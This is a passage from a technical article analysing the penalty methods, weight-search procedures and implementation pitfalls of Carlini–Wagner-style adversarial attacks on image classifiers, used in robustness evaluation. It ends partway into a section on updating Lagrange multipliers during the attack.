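The threshold also depends on the norm. It is 1/7 for the unsquared L∞ distance and 1/4 for the unsquared L1 distance. On the same image and classifier, an attack with a weight of 0.18 would therefore succeed under L∞ but fail under L2 and L1.

The minimiser of the third objective, which uses the quadratic penalty, has a margin of 4/(2 + 25ρ). This is positive for every finite ρ, so with exact minimisation the attack gets closer to the boundary as ρ rises but never succeeds. For large ρ, the margin is about 0.16/ρ, in line with Nocedal and Wright's general estimate of λ*/ρ.

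The attack can close the gap by aiming slightly past the boundary. If it penalises max(0, g + 0.16/ρ)² instead, its minimiser lies exactly on the boundary, even for ρ = 1. The required shift is λ*/ρ, so it depends on the unknown multiplier, which augmented Lagrangian methods estimate during the optimisation. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), which uses such a method to find a single perturbation for a whole set of inputs, notes that the multipliers help satisfy the constraints without driving the penalty parameters to infinity.

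Raising ρ without limit makes the quadratic objective ill-conditioned, meaning that its curvature is much larger in some directions than in others. On the correctly classified side, the curvature is 2 + 25ρ along w but only 2 at right angles to it. With ρ = 100, these are 2,502 and 2. Plain gradient descent then needs a step size below 0.0008 to remain stable along w, and at that step size it takes more than 1,400 steps to shrink an error at right angles to w by a factor of ten.

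**The log barrier.** The fourth objective is defined only where g is negative, so the attack must start from an image that the network already misclassifies. The term −t · log(−g) grows without limit as the margin approaches zero, which keeps the attack on the misclassified side. The minimum for a given t is at a distance of (2 + √(4 + 50t))/10, which falls toward 0.4 as t shrinks. Stopping a barrier method early still yields an adversarial example, only a more distant one. The quadratic penalty approaches the boundary from the other side, so it leaves the attacker with a correctly classified image. The LogBarrier attack builds on the barrier idea.

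### Why an exact penalty has a kink

The hinge penalty is exact but its square is not, because their slopes differ at the boundary. Nocedal and Wright show that a penalty of this kind has to be nonsmooth to be exact. A smooth penalty that is zero when the constraint holds and positive otherwise must have zero slope at the boundary. The closest adversarial example lies on that boundary, so it can minimise the smooth objective only if the gradient of the distance is also zero there. In the two-pixel example, the distance gradient has length 0.8, and the minimiser of the smooth objective lies on the correctly classified side.

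For the relaxation to be exact in a convex problem, the slope of the weighted penalty just past zero violation must be at least the multiplier, not merely positive. If the slope is strictly larger, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions. *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) credits this condition, in a historical review, to Dimitri Bertsekas, who published it in 1975. The slope is c for the hinge and zero for the quadratic penalty, whatever the value of ρ.

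The kink in these penalties causes practical difficulties, and Burke calls their use in algorithms controversial because they are not differentiable. According to Nocedal and Wright, nonsmooth penalty methods fell out of favour in the 1990s because the weight was hard to choose, but interest in them later revived, partly because of better rules for updating it.

### Testing the equivalence claim

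Carlini and Wagner replace the constraint with a penalty and call the two problems "equivalent, in the sense that there exists c > 0" for which the optimal solutions match, but they give no proof. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) restates the attack as a penalty method with a parameter that is "large enough", which assumes that a large enough finite value exists.

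For the hinge, it is easy to work out when this is true. Compare the closest adversarial example δ* with every other perturbation. Other adversarial examples also have zero penalty and are at least as far away, so none of them can have a lower objective. The only possible rivals are perturbations that are closer but still correctly classified. Such a δ saves D* − D(δ) in distance and costs c · g(δ) in penalty. It fails to beat δ* if and only if

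c ≥ (D* − D(δ))/g(δ).

A weight that works must satisfy this for all such rivals, so the threshold is the supremum of the ratio, the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. If the supremum is finite, the claim is true and any larger weight makes the closest adversarial examples the only minimisers, but if it is infinite, no weight works. In the two-pixel example, the ratio along w is (0.4 + s)/5, which rises from 0.08 at the clean image toward 0.16 at the boundary, so the threshold is again 0.16.

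The numerator is never larger than D*, so the ratio can become infinite only if there are correctly classified points whose margin approaches zero faster than the distance they save. This happens with a single pixel, a squared distance D = δ², and

g = (1 − δ)² for δ below 1, and g = 0 from 1 onwards.

This function satisfies Carlini and Wagner's condition, because it is zero or less exactly where the attack succeeds. The closest adversarial example is δ = 1, and the ratio is (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The penalised objective δ² + c(1 − δ)² has its minimum at δ = c/(1 + c), which is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.99 for c = 100. No finite c puts the minimum at δ = 1, so the claim is false in general.

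The function g reaches zero with zero slope, so its hinge behaves like a quadratic penalty. The trade-off curve between distance and margin is (1 − √u)², which becomes vertical as u approaches zero, so no finite penalty weight can match its slope there.

### Calmness and constraint qualifications

The optimisation literature calls the missing property calmness. A problem is calm at a solution if relaxing the constraint by a small amount u can improve the objective by at most some constant times u. Burke proves that a problem is calm at a solution if and only if some finite penalty weight is exact near that solution. The constant in the definition serves as the weight.

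*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) gives a global version. A penalty proportional to the violation is exact if and only if the trade-off curve does not drop infinitely steeply at zero and the penalised objective is bounded below for some weight. An attack that uses the hinge always meets the second condition, since neither the distance nor the hinge can be negative. Exactness for such an attack therefore depends only on the steepness of the curve at zero, which agrees with the ratio test.

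Calmness is hard to check directly because it refers to the unknown solution. Constraint qualifications are conditions on the constraint functions that guarantee calmness. If an attack's solution lies strictly inside the box, a nonzero margin gradient at the solution is enough. The two-pixel margin meets this condition because its gradient has length 5, but the counterexample's gradient is zero at δ = 1. In *Enhanced Optimality Conditions and Exact Penalty Functions*, Bertsekas and Koksal (2000) identify a weaker property, pseudonormality, that links the classical constraint qualifications to exact penalties.

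The required weight follows from a theorem by Frank Clarke, which Burke presents in his paper. If the objective changes by at most *L* per unit of movement, adding *L* times the distance to the feasible set gives an exact penalty. An attack can't compute the distance to the nearest misclassified image, but if that distance is never more than *a* times the margin, a hinge on the margin with weight *a* · *L* is enough. In the two-pixel example with unsquared L2 distance, *L* is 1 and the distance to the boundary is one fifth of the margin, so *a* is 0.2 and the weight is 0.2, the threshold in the table.

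The equivalence claim still holds for many real networks. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST and CIFAR-10 models consist of convolutions, fully connected layers, max pooling and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, so their logits are piecewise linear. The box of valid images can therefore be divided into finitely many regions where the logits are linear and the same rival class is strongest, which makes the margin linear in each region. The distance to the nearest adversarial example in a region is at most some constant times the margin, and if a region contains none, the margin there stays above some positive number. A single constant therefore works for the whole box, and the hinge on the logits has a finite exact weight for every image that has an adversarial example.

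The argument doesn't show that the constant is small, however, and a region where the margin is almost flat can require an enormous weight. Networks with smooth activations have no such guarantee of a finite constant, although it would be unusual for the margin to flatten out exactly at the boundary. Burke cites a result that calmness holds for almost every small shift of the constraint, as long as the shifted problems still have solutions. In the counterexample, relaxing the constraint to g ≤ 0.0001 moves the solution to δ = 0.99 and makes the hinge exact for c ≥ 99.

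### A problem that no multiplier solves

The unclipped margin can fail even when the trade-off curve has a finite slope. Suppose one pixel can move between 0 and 2, with D = δ² and g = 1 − δ⁴. The closest adversarial example is again δ = 1, at D* = 1. The trade-off curve is √(1 − u), which has slope −0.5 at u = 0, so the multiplier is 0.5.

The Lagrangian is

δ² + λ(1 − δ⁴).

In terms of x = δ², the Lagrangian is x + λ − λx², which is concave for positive λ, so its minimum is at one end of the interval. If λ is below 0.25, the minimiser is δ = 0, which leaves the input unchanged. If λ is above 0.25, the minimiser is δ = 2, twice as far as necessary. At exactly 0.25, the two ends tie. No λ gives δ = 1 as the minimiser. Even when λ equals the Lagrange multiplier, 0.5, δ = 1 is a local maximum of the Lagrangian.

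This happens because the trade-off curve bulges upward. For a given λ, minimising the Lagrangian amounts to pushing a straight line of slope −λ up against the curve from below. Such a line can touch this curve only at its two ends, u = 1 and u = −15. At u = 0, the line through both ends has a height of 0.25, while the curve has a height of 1. The best lower bound from the dual problem is also 0.25, so the duality gap is 0.75.

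This cannot happen when the distance and the margin are both convex, as in the two-pixel example, because the trade-off curve is then convex too and a line touches it at every point. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that a fixed weight equal to the multiplier then recovers the constrained solution. They use the limits of this result to argue against fixed penalties in deep learning, with an example much like the one above. The task is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε for x between 0 and π/2. The correct answer is arcsin ε, but no weight produces it. Every weight below 1 gives π/2, which violates the constraint, and every weight above 1 gives 0, which satisfies it with far more room than necessary.

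Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that act only on violations, and the hinge is such a penalty. In the δ⁴ example, the ratio (D* − D)/g equals 1/(1 + δ²), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the clean image. The hinge is therefore exact for c > 1, while at c = 1 the constrained optimum ties with the clean image. Because the margin is clipped at zero, moving past the constraint boundary no longer lowers the penalty, so the minimizer doesn't jump to δ = 2. The confidence parameter κ doesn't undo this, because max(g, −κ) is a hinge for the stricter constraint g ≤ −κ, shifted by a constant.

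The threshold of 1 is twice the multiplier. Nocedal and Wright's theorem requires only a weight above the multiplier, because it guarantees only a local minimum. With c = 0.75, δ = 1 is a local minimum with an objective of 1, but the clean image has a lower objective of 0.75. On a non-convex problem, a weight just above the multiplier is enough to keep an attack at the boundary once it arrives, but it may not be enough to make the objective lower there than at the clean image.

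### Relaxation error and optimisation error

Gradient descent may fail to find an adversarial example even when the weight makes the relaxation exact. In the δ⁴ example with the hinge, the slope of the objective below δ = 1 is 2δ − 4cδ³, which is negative only if δ² exceeds 1/(2c). An attack that starts at δ = 0.1 therefore moves outward only if c exceeds 50. With c = 2, the global minimum is at the closest adversarial example, but gradient descent from δ = 0.1 goes back to the clean image.

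The attack can fail in two ways. A relaxation error occurs when the minimiser of the relaxed objective is not the closest adversarial example. An optimisation error occurs when the algorithm does not find that minimiser. In the δ⁴ example, the attack returns to the clean image with both c = 0.5 and c = 2. With c = 0.5, the clean image is the minimiser of the relaxed objective, so there is only a relaxation error. With c = 2, the minimiser is the closest adversarial example but the algorithm does not find it, so there is only an optimisation error.

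Setting c to 100 gets the attack moving but makes the slope change sharply at the boundary, from nearly −400 on one side to 2 on the other. With a step size of 0.01 and δ clipped to the interval, the attack settles into a cycle once it reaches the boundary. The distance term shrinks δ by 2% per step, from 2 down to 1.006. The next step takes it just below 1, and the penalty then sends it back to 2. An attack that keeps its closest success would report 1.006, which is nearly right, but one that returns its last point could report anything up to 2. A step size small enough to keep the penalty from moving δ by more than 0.01 would avoid the cycle, but the attack would then need almost 7,000 steps to get from 0.1 to the boundary.

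If the attack starts exactly at δ = 0, no weight helps, because the slope there is zero for every c. This point violates the constraint, yet no small movement reduces the violation to first order. Nocedal and Wright call such points infeasible stationary points and show that penalty methods can converge to them. They guarantee that the quadratic penalty method finds a global solution only if each subproblem is solved to its global minimum, which they note can't be done in general.

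An attacker can sometimes tell which kind of error has occurred by comparing objective values. If a known adversarial example has a lower relaxed objective than the point the attack returned, the optimiser has missed a better point. With the hinge, the penalty is zero at every adversarial example, so the objective there is the distance, and an adversarial example can never be the global minimiser when a closer one exists. A hinge attack that succeeds at too great a distance has therefore made an optimisation error, and a relaxation error can only cause a failure to misclassify. With the unclipped margin, a relaxation error can also cause too great a distance, because the exact minimiser can lie well past the boundary.

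Carlini and Wagner's measurements are consistent with this. They ran the attack on MNIST with the hinge on the logits, using fixed weights c from 0.01 to 100. Below c = 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, as expected for weights below the threshold for exactness. Above c = 1 it always succeeded, but the mean distance grew with c. With a perfect optimiser, the distance would have stayed constant once c exceeded the threshold for every image. Carlini and Wagner prefer the smallest weight that works, because gradient descent then reduces both terms together instead of reducing one of them first.

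Most attacks provide no evidence about their own optimisation error. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that penalty methods are not guaranteed to return a feasible point, and that the usual attacks stop after a fixed number of iterations without assessing the result. They raised the iteration limits of two attacks from AutoAttack, FAB (which looks for the minimum distance) and APGD (which works within a fixed perturbation budget), and ran them on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The iteration at which each attack found its best result varied widely from image to image and often came after the default limit. For some images, even the raised limits of 500 and 1,000 iterations may have been too low.

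Before stopping, their own solver checks the constraint violation and an estimate of how close the point is to being stationary. In the δ⁴ example, an attack stuck at δ = 0 would pass the stationarity check but fail the feasibility check, so the user would know something was wrong. But the checks can't detect an attack that has settled on a distant part of the boundary, because such a point can be both feasible and stationary.

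The two errors also call for opposite changes to the weight. Raising c can remove a relaxation error, but past the threshold for exactness it makes the objective steeper on one side of the boundary and harder to minimise. Ideally, an attack would set c just above whichever is larger, this threshold or the weight needed to move the optimiser from its starting point. The threshold depends on D*, the quantity the attack is supposed to measure, and the other weight depends on the starting point, so an attack has to find a workable c by trial or adjust it as it runs.

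## Searching for the weight: the Carlini–Wagner procedure

Carlini and Wagner find the weight, c, by trial. Their L2 attack minimises the penalised objective at one value of c, then raises c if the network doesn't predict the target and lowers it if it does. It repeats this and returns the closest adversarial example from all the runs. Their L0 and L∞ attacks use a similar search with other measures of distance.

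### The L2 attack step by step

For a given c, the attack minimises

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

over w, where f is the hinge on the logits. The paper gives few details of the search over c, but the code does. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, proceeds as follows:

1. Set c to 0.001, with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 10^10.
2. Start from the clean image, clear Adam's record of past gradients, and take 10,000 Adam steps at this c with a learning rate of 0.01.
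3. At every step, check whether the network predicts the target. If it does, and the image is closer than any earlier success, store the image.
4. If any of the 10,000 steps succeeded, lower the upper bound to c. Otherwise, raise the lower bound to c.
5. If no run has succeeded yet, multiply c by 10. Otherwise, set c to the midpoint of the two bounds.
6. Return to step 2 until nine values of c have had their turn, then output the stored image.

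For the two-pixel classifier with squared L2 distance, the hinge is exact for c ≥ 0.16. If every run reaches its minimum and a tie counts as a success, the search fails at c = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, succeeds at 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, fails at 0.156 and succeeds at 0.184. The last value tried is 15% above the threshold.

A run counts as a success if the network predicts the target at any step, even if the attack later drifts back across the boundary. Momentum can carry an attack past the boundary at a c that is slightly too small to keep it there, so the smallest successful c may lie below the threshold for exactness. This does no harm, because the code has already stored the successful image.

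The code also offers early stopping, which is off by default in this version. Every 1,000 steps, it compares the objective with its value at the previous check and ends the run unless the objective has fallen by at least 0.01%. The comparison uses the sum over all images in the batch, so the run can end while one image is still improving if the others have stalled.

Nine values of c, each ten times the last, reach only 100,000, far below the upper bound of 10^10 and too low for the surrogate f4, which needed a c of about 10^6 on average. If the user asks for ten or more values, the code uses the upper bound for the last one. According to a comment in *cw.py*, a version for the PyTorch framework, this guarantees one attempt at the largest weight, where success is most likely, and cannot spoil the result because the attack keeps its closest success. But if an earlier run has succeeded, the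 upper bound is the smallest successful c, so the last run repeats an old one. In *attack_cw.py*, a port of the L∞ attack, a programmer comments that the purpose of the final run is not obvious. The upper bound there starts at infinity, so if every earlier run has failed, the last one multiplies the hinge by infinity and the pixel values become invalid numbers.

Carlini and Wagner also suggest restarting from several random points, drawn from a ball around the original image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. This makes the attack less likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum. The code above always starts from the clean image.

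### Keeping the pixels in range

Carlini and Wagner compared the change of variables with two other ways of keeping pixels between 0 and 1.

One method is projection, which clips the image after every gradient step. Carlini and Wagner were concerned that the optimiser doesn't account for this change, so momentum from earlier steps no longer fits the clipped image.

The other method leaves the variables unbounded and clips them only inside f. If a pixel's variable is 1.3, f is computed with that pixel set to 1, and a small change to the variable doesn't change f. The derivative of f with respect to that variable is therefore zero, even when a darker pixel would help the attack.

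The table shows the mean L2 distances on MNIST with the hinge on the logits. The columns are for each image's easiest target class, a random one, and its hardest. All attacks succeeded.

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of variables | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside f | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |

Clipping inside f is clearly worse, by 18% for random targets, but projection is as good as the change of variables and slightly better for the two harder kinds of target. With f2, the hinge on the probabilities, projection succeeded on 74% of random targets, compared with 44% for the change of variables. The tanh is therefore convenient but doesn't account for the attack's strength.

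It also has a drawback for pixels near black or white. The slope of the pixel value with respect to w is 2x(1 − x), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01, and zero for a black pixel, whose w would be minus infinity. Carlini's code avoids the infinity by shrinking the range very slightly, which puts a black pixel at w ≈ −7.6, where the slope is a million times smaller than for mid-grey. Adam compensates for small gradients, but w still has to rise by more than 5 before the pixel reaches 0.01, which takes hundreds of steps at a learning rate of 0.01. This hardly matters in a run of 10,000 steps, but an attack with only 50 or 100 steps will barely change a black background.

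### Rounding to 256 levels

The 256 levels of a stored image are 1/255 apart, so the rounding at the end of the attack erases any change smaller than 1/510, about 0.002. This is rarely a problem for the fast gradient sign method with a change of 0.1 per pixel, but it is a much bigger problem for minimum-distance attacks on large images. Carlini and Wagner report a mean L2 distance of 0.32 for untargeted attacks on Inception v3. If an attack spread this evenly over all 268,203 coordinates, each would change by only 0.0006, and rounding would restore the original image. Real perturbations are uneven, so part of them survives, but the model may still classify the rounded image correctly.

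The greedy search that repairs such images never failed in the paper's experiments, and the paper's success rates are for rounded images. Anyone who omits the rounding step may report distances that no stored image can achieve.

### Why the smallest successful weight

Carlini and Wagner checked how much an attacker loses by using the smallest c that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best that any c achieved in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. In nearly a third of cases, some larger c gave a distance at least 5% shorter, which is one reason to store the closest success from every run rather than only the result at the final c.

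In the fixed-weight experiment on MNIST, setting c far above the threshold increased the mean distance. The paper attributes this to the early steps becoming greedy and ignoring the distance.

A variant of the two-pixel example shows how this can happen with Adam. Let the margin be 2 − δ₁ − 7δ₂, so the second pixel matters seven times as much as the first. The closest adversarial example is (0.04, 0.28), at a distance of 0.283, and the hinge is exact for c ≥ 0.08. While the gradients are steady, Adam moves both pixels by about the same amount per step, because it divides each pixel's gradient by its recent size. Before the boundary, each pixel stops where the distance term balances the penalty, at δ₁ = c/2 for the first pixel and δ₂ = 7c/2 for the second.

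With c = 0.08, the balance points are 0.04 and 0.28. The first pixel stops early while the second continues, and the attack reaches the closest point on the boundary, apart from some overshoot due to momentum. With c = 8, the balance points are far outside the valid range, so the first pixel does not stop early. Both pixels rise together until the attack reaches the boundary at (0.25, 0.25), where the distance is 0.354, 25% more than the minimum.

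The attack can still improve by moving along the boundary, but only slowly. Just past the boundary, only the distance term contributes a gradient, and Adam divides this small gradient by a running average dominated by the large penalty gradients. A larger c increases the penalty gradients and slows the movement further.

Adam's equal steps can't be the whole explanation, because Carlini and Wagner obtained solutions of the same quality with plain gradient descent and with momentum. A small c also lets the distance term correct the path during optimization where the boundary is curved.

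### Does success at one weight imply success at every larger one?

Bisection assumes that it does. With the hinge and a perfect optimiser, the assumption is correct. Take two weights c₁ < c₂, and let their minimisers have distances D₁ and D₂ and hinge values f₁ and f₂. Each minimiser is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

D₁ + c₁f₁ ≤ D₂ + c₁f₂,

D₂ + c₂f₂ ≤ D₁ + c₂f₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (c₂ − c₁)(f₂ − f₁) ≤ 0, so f₂ is no larger than f₁. If the hinge is zero at the smaller weight, it is also zero at the larger one.

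Gradient descent offers no such guarantee. Suppose an image consists of a single black pixel, and the network predicts the target only if the attack raises the pixel's value by an amount δ between 0.3 and 0.5. Then f = max(0, |δ − 0.4| − 0.1), and the hinge is exact for c above 0.6. The attack runs plain gradient descent on δ² + c · f from δ = 0, with a step size of 0.1 and δ clipped to between 0 and 1. With c = 1, δ moves through 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and 0.295 to 0.336, so the attack succeeds at the fifth step. With c = 6, the first step takes δ to 0.6, past the target region. The second step would take it to −0.12, which is clipped to 0, so δ alternates between 0 and 0.6 forever.

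A search that started at c = 6 would fail, fail again at 60 and 600, and never try 1. Starting at 0.001 avoids this because the search reaches the working values first. Adam also makes such a jump less likely, since its step size hardly depends on c.

Too few iterations can also make the search settle on a larger c than necessary. In the example, an attack with only ten steps fails for every c between 0.6 and 0.67, although it would succeed with more steps. If early stopping gives some runs more steps than others, a smaller c may succeed where a larger one fails.

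In the paper's MNIST curve, the attack succeeded on every image at every tested c above 1, up to 100, so raising c between those values never turned a success into a failure. Below 1, the curve shows only averages, which could hide images that succeed at one weight and fail at a slightly larger one.

### The spread of the best weights and the cost of finding them

In their 2018 paper, Rony and colleagues recorded the best c that the search found for each MNIST image. The values ranged from 2^−11 (about 0.0005) to 2^5 (32), a factor of 65,536 within a single dataset of small greyscale images.

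Nine runs of 10,000 steps require up to 90,000 gradient computations per image. With early stopping, Rony and colleagues measured averages of 54,007 on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet for untargeted attacks. On one graphics card, attacking 1,000 images took 14 minutes for MNIST, 30 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 35 hours for ImageNet. At about two minutes per ImageNet image, the attack is practical for altering a single image, but it is slow for large evaluations and too slow for adversarial training, which needs new examples at every training step.

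The obvious economy is to fix c or shorten the search. Rony and colleagues tried both with a budget of 100 steps, after choosing the best learning rate and initial c for each dataset from a grid of 35 combinations. The table shows success rates for the hardest target class. (The full-search result for ImageNet is Carlini and Wagner's own.)

| Dataset | One fixed c, 100 steps | Four values of c, 25 steps each | Full search |
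|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31.7% | 69.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 98.7% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 66.2% | 80.6% | 100% |

Even a well-chosen fixed c failed on two thirds of the hardest MNIST targets. Trying four values of c more than doubled the success rate, although each run had only a quarter of the steps. But the short runs found adversarial examples that were farther from the original images. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where all three versions succeeded on every image, the mean distance was 0.47 for the full search, 0.99 for the fixed c and 1.58 for the short search. An attacker limited to 100 steps must choose between finding more adversarial examples and finding closer ones.

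The best learning rates on MNIST were 0.1 for the fixed c and 0.5 for the short search, compared with 0.01 on the other two datasets. This fits the calculation for black pixels above, because most of an MNIST image is black and its background would hardly have moved after 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

### What goes wrong in ported code

Many people run the attack from a library whose settings differ from the original. Baidu (2019) includes a version in its Perceptron robustness benchmark. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, omits the search over c because it takes too long. The last column of the table shows the largest c that each default search can reach.

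| Implementation | Initial c | Values of c | Steps per value | Largest c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 0.001 | 9 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| *cw.py* | 0.001 | 5 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Baidu | 0.01 | 5 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Torchattacks | 1 | 1 | 50 | 1 |

A fixed c of 1 can be too small or too large. If all logits of the two-pixel classifier were ten times smaller, the hinge would need a c of at least 1.6. With c = 1, the attack would stop at a distance of 0.25, short of the boundary at 0.4, and the classifier would look robust at any distance. On an image whose best c is 0.001, c = 1 is a thousand times too large.

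The code of Torchattacks has other features that can make a model look stronger than it is:

- It converts pixels to w without shrinking the range first, so pixels at exactly 0 or 1 get an infinite w and a zero gradient. They never change. On MNIST, the attack can alter the strokes of a digit but can't add anything to the black background.
- To exclude a class from the maximum, it sets that class's logit to zero, where Carlini subtracts 10,000. If all logits are negative, both terms of the margin become zero and the hinge vanishes although the attack hasn't succeeded. A model that outputs log-probabilities, which are never positive, would therefore be immune.
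- It checks the total objective of the batch every five steps and ends the attack on all images if the total has risen.
- For images where the attack fails, it returns the clean image. A user who averages the distances without checking the labels counts each failure as a perturbation of size zero.

The search over c in *cw.py* can fail to work as intended because each run starts where the previous one ended, not from the clean image. If that point is already adversarial, the new run counts as a success from its first step, however small c is. The upper bound can then fall below the smallest c that works, and every later run is wasted. The attack still returns its closest success, but without the refinement the search was meant to provide.

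### L0: freezing pixels one by one

The L0 distance has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner use the L2 attack to find pixels that can stay unchanged. They first run it on all pixels, then restore the pixel that contributes least and keep it fixed at its original value. They repeat this with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails, and the last successful image is the result. A pixel's contribution is the size of its change multiplied by the gradient of f at that pixel. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change instead gave L0 distances 1.5 times as large.

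In the original two-pixel example, the L2 solution is (0.24, 0.32) and the gradient has components of size 3 and 4, so the contributions are 0.72 and 1.28. The attack freezes the first pixel because its contribution is smaller. The second can then reach the boundary alone with a change of 0.5, if it starts low enough to increase by that much. Freezing the second pixel instead would have been worse, because the first would need a change of 0.67.

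Each round searches for its own c, starting at 10^−4 and doubling it until the attack succeeds or c exceeds 10^10. In the example, the first round succeeds at c = 0.2048. With the first pixel frozen, the hinge is exact only for c of at least 0.25, so the second round doubles c once more, to 0.4096. Bisection would add little here, because each round only has to test whether a set of pixels is sufficient, not find the smallest L2 distance those pixels allow.

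Each round also starts from the previous solution, since freezing one pixel usually changes little. Carlini (2016) saves more time in *l0_attack.py* by freezing several pixels at once, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels. With 400 changed pixels, that is up to six per round. The code starts c at 0.001, stops if c reaches two million, and ends each run at its first success.

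### L∞: a shrinking threshold

The L∞ distance has a gradient, but only for the pixel with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.5 and 0.499, the distance term reduces the first and lets the second grow. A step later their roles are reversed, and the attack swings back and forth without progress. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

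c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ).

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current image. As in the L0 attack, it doubles c after each failure. Before multiplying, *attack_cw.py* lowers τ to the largest actual change if that is smaller. It stops at 1/256, about one pixel level, which would take 53 reductions from 1 without this shortcut.

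This means the attack takes a lot of computation if the search covers both τ and c. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) tried 8 values of c and 30 of τ on MNIST, with up to 2,000 steps for each pair, or up to 480,000 steps per image. They tested only 100 images. They also divided Adam's learning rate by c, which they found critical for success.

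Baidu's L∞ version penalises only the largest change, the form Carlini and Wagner rejected because it gave very poor results. The code also leaves out the sign of the change when it computes the gradient, so if the pixel with the largest change has become darker, the distance term darkens it further and increases the distance it should reduce.

### EAD: adding an L1 term

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, extend the L2 attack to perturbations with a small L1 norm. Their attack minimises

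c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²,

with every pixel between 0 and 1. Setting β = 0 gives the Carlini–Wagner objective. The name stands for "elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks", after the statistical method that combines the same two norms.

For the two-pixel classifier, the solution is

δ = ((12 − 4β)/50, (16 + 3β)/50)

for β up to 3. It moves from (0.24, 0.32) at β = 0 to (0.16, 0.38) at β = 1 and (0, 0.5) at β = 3. The L1 norm falls from 0.56 to 0.54 and 0.5, while the L2 norm rises from 0.4 to 0.412 and 0.5. The smallest exact c also rises, from 0.16 to 0.44 and 1, because each reduction of the margin now costs more. An attacker who changes β therefore has to search for c again.

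The change of variables doesn't suit this objective. When Chen and colleagues tried it, varying β had little effect on the result. The L1 term is useful because it sets many entries of the perturbation to exactly zero, but ordinary gradient steps jump back and forth across zero and rarely land on it.

Their attack uses iterative shrinkage instead. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the other two terms and then adjusts each pixel. If a pixel is within β of its original value, the attack restores that value. Otherwise, it moves the pixel toward the original by β and clips it to the valid range. With β = 0.01 and an original value of 0.5, a pixel at 0.508 returns to 0.5 and one at 0.53 moves to 0.52. An accelerated version adds momentum between iterations. At the end, the attack selects the successful example with either the smallest L1 distance or the smallest combined distance.

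The printed formula in *EAD* moves each pixel by β, whereas standard iterative shrinkage moves it by β times the step size. Where the iteration converges, the L1 term therefore has an effective weight of β divided by the step size. This weight is 100β at the initial step size of 0.01 and grows as the step size decays.

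## Updating the multiplier during the attack

The Carlini–Wagner search changes c only between runs. An attack can instead adjust c after every step, raising it while the classifier is still right and lowering it once the classifier is wrong. A single run then replaces the search's nine runs, and c acts as a running estimate of the Lagrange multiplier λ.

### The Lagrangian as a game

The usual way to derive such a rule is to treat the Lagrangian, D(δ) + λ · g(δ), as a game in which one player chooses δ to make it small and the other chooses λ ≥ 0 to make it large. When the λ-player moves second, it can make the Lagrangian arbitrarily large by raising λ if the margin g is positive. If g is negative, its best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only the distance. The δ-player must therefore choose a δ that causes misclassification, and the best one has the smallest distance, so the game has the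 same solution as the original problem. If the λ-player moves first instead, the game becomes the dual problem, whose value can be lower.

The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to λ is simply g, so a gradient step for the λ-player is

λ ← max(0, λ + ηg),

where η is its step size. While the attack fails, g is positive and λ rises. Once it succeeds, g is negative and λ falls. The floor at zero is there because a negative weight would reward correct classification. The update costs almost nothing, since the attack has to compute the logits anyway. It does need the unclipped margin, though. The hinge is zero after success, so with max(0, g) in place of g, λ could never come down.

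Alternating or combining this step with gradient descent on δ gives gradient descent–ascent. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) credits this method to Arrow and colleagues in 1958.

### Solving for δ exactly at each step

For the two-pixel classifier with squared L2 distance, the best δ for a given λ has length 2.5λ and margin 2 − 12.5λ. If the attack solves for δ exactly before each change of λ, the update is

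λ ← max(0, λ + η(2 − 12.5λ)).

Its fixed point is λ = 0.16, the true multiplier. Each step multiplies the error in λ by 1 − 12.5η, so the method converges only if η is below 0.16. (The step-size limit and the multiplier are equal by coincidence.)

With η = 0.04, each update halves the gap between λ and 0.16. Starting from zero, λ goes through 0.08, 0.12 and 0.14, and the perturbation grows to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. The attack never succeeds, because λ approaches 0.16 from below. With η = 0.12, the gap also halves but changes sign each time, so the perturbation sizes are 0.6, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, and the attack succeeds at every other update. With η = 0.2, λ alternates between 0 and 0.4 forever.

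The limit on η is 4 divided by the squared length of the margin's gradient. If all logits are ten times larger, this limit drops by a factor of 100, from 0.16 to 0.0016, while the multiplier drops only by a factor of ten. An additive update is therefore even more sensitive to the scale of the logits than a fixed weight.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

An attack on a real network can't solve for δ exactly, so it moves both variables a little at a time. Suppose it takes gradient steps of size 0.1 on δ and uses η = 0.04, which caused no trouble above. Both updates use the values from the previous step, and both variables start at zero. The middle columns of the table show the result. (The last two columns show a remedy that is explained below.)

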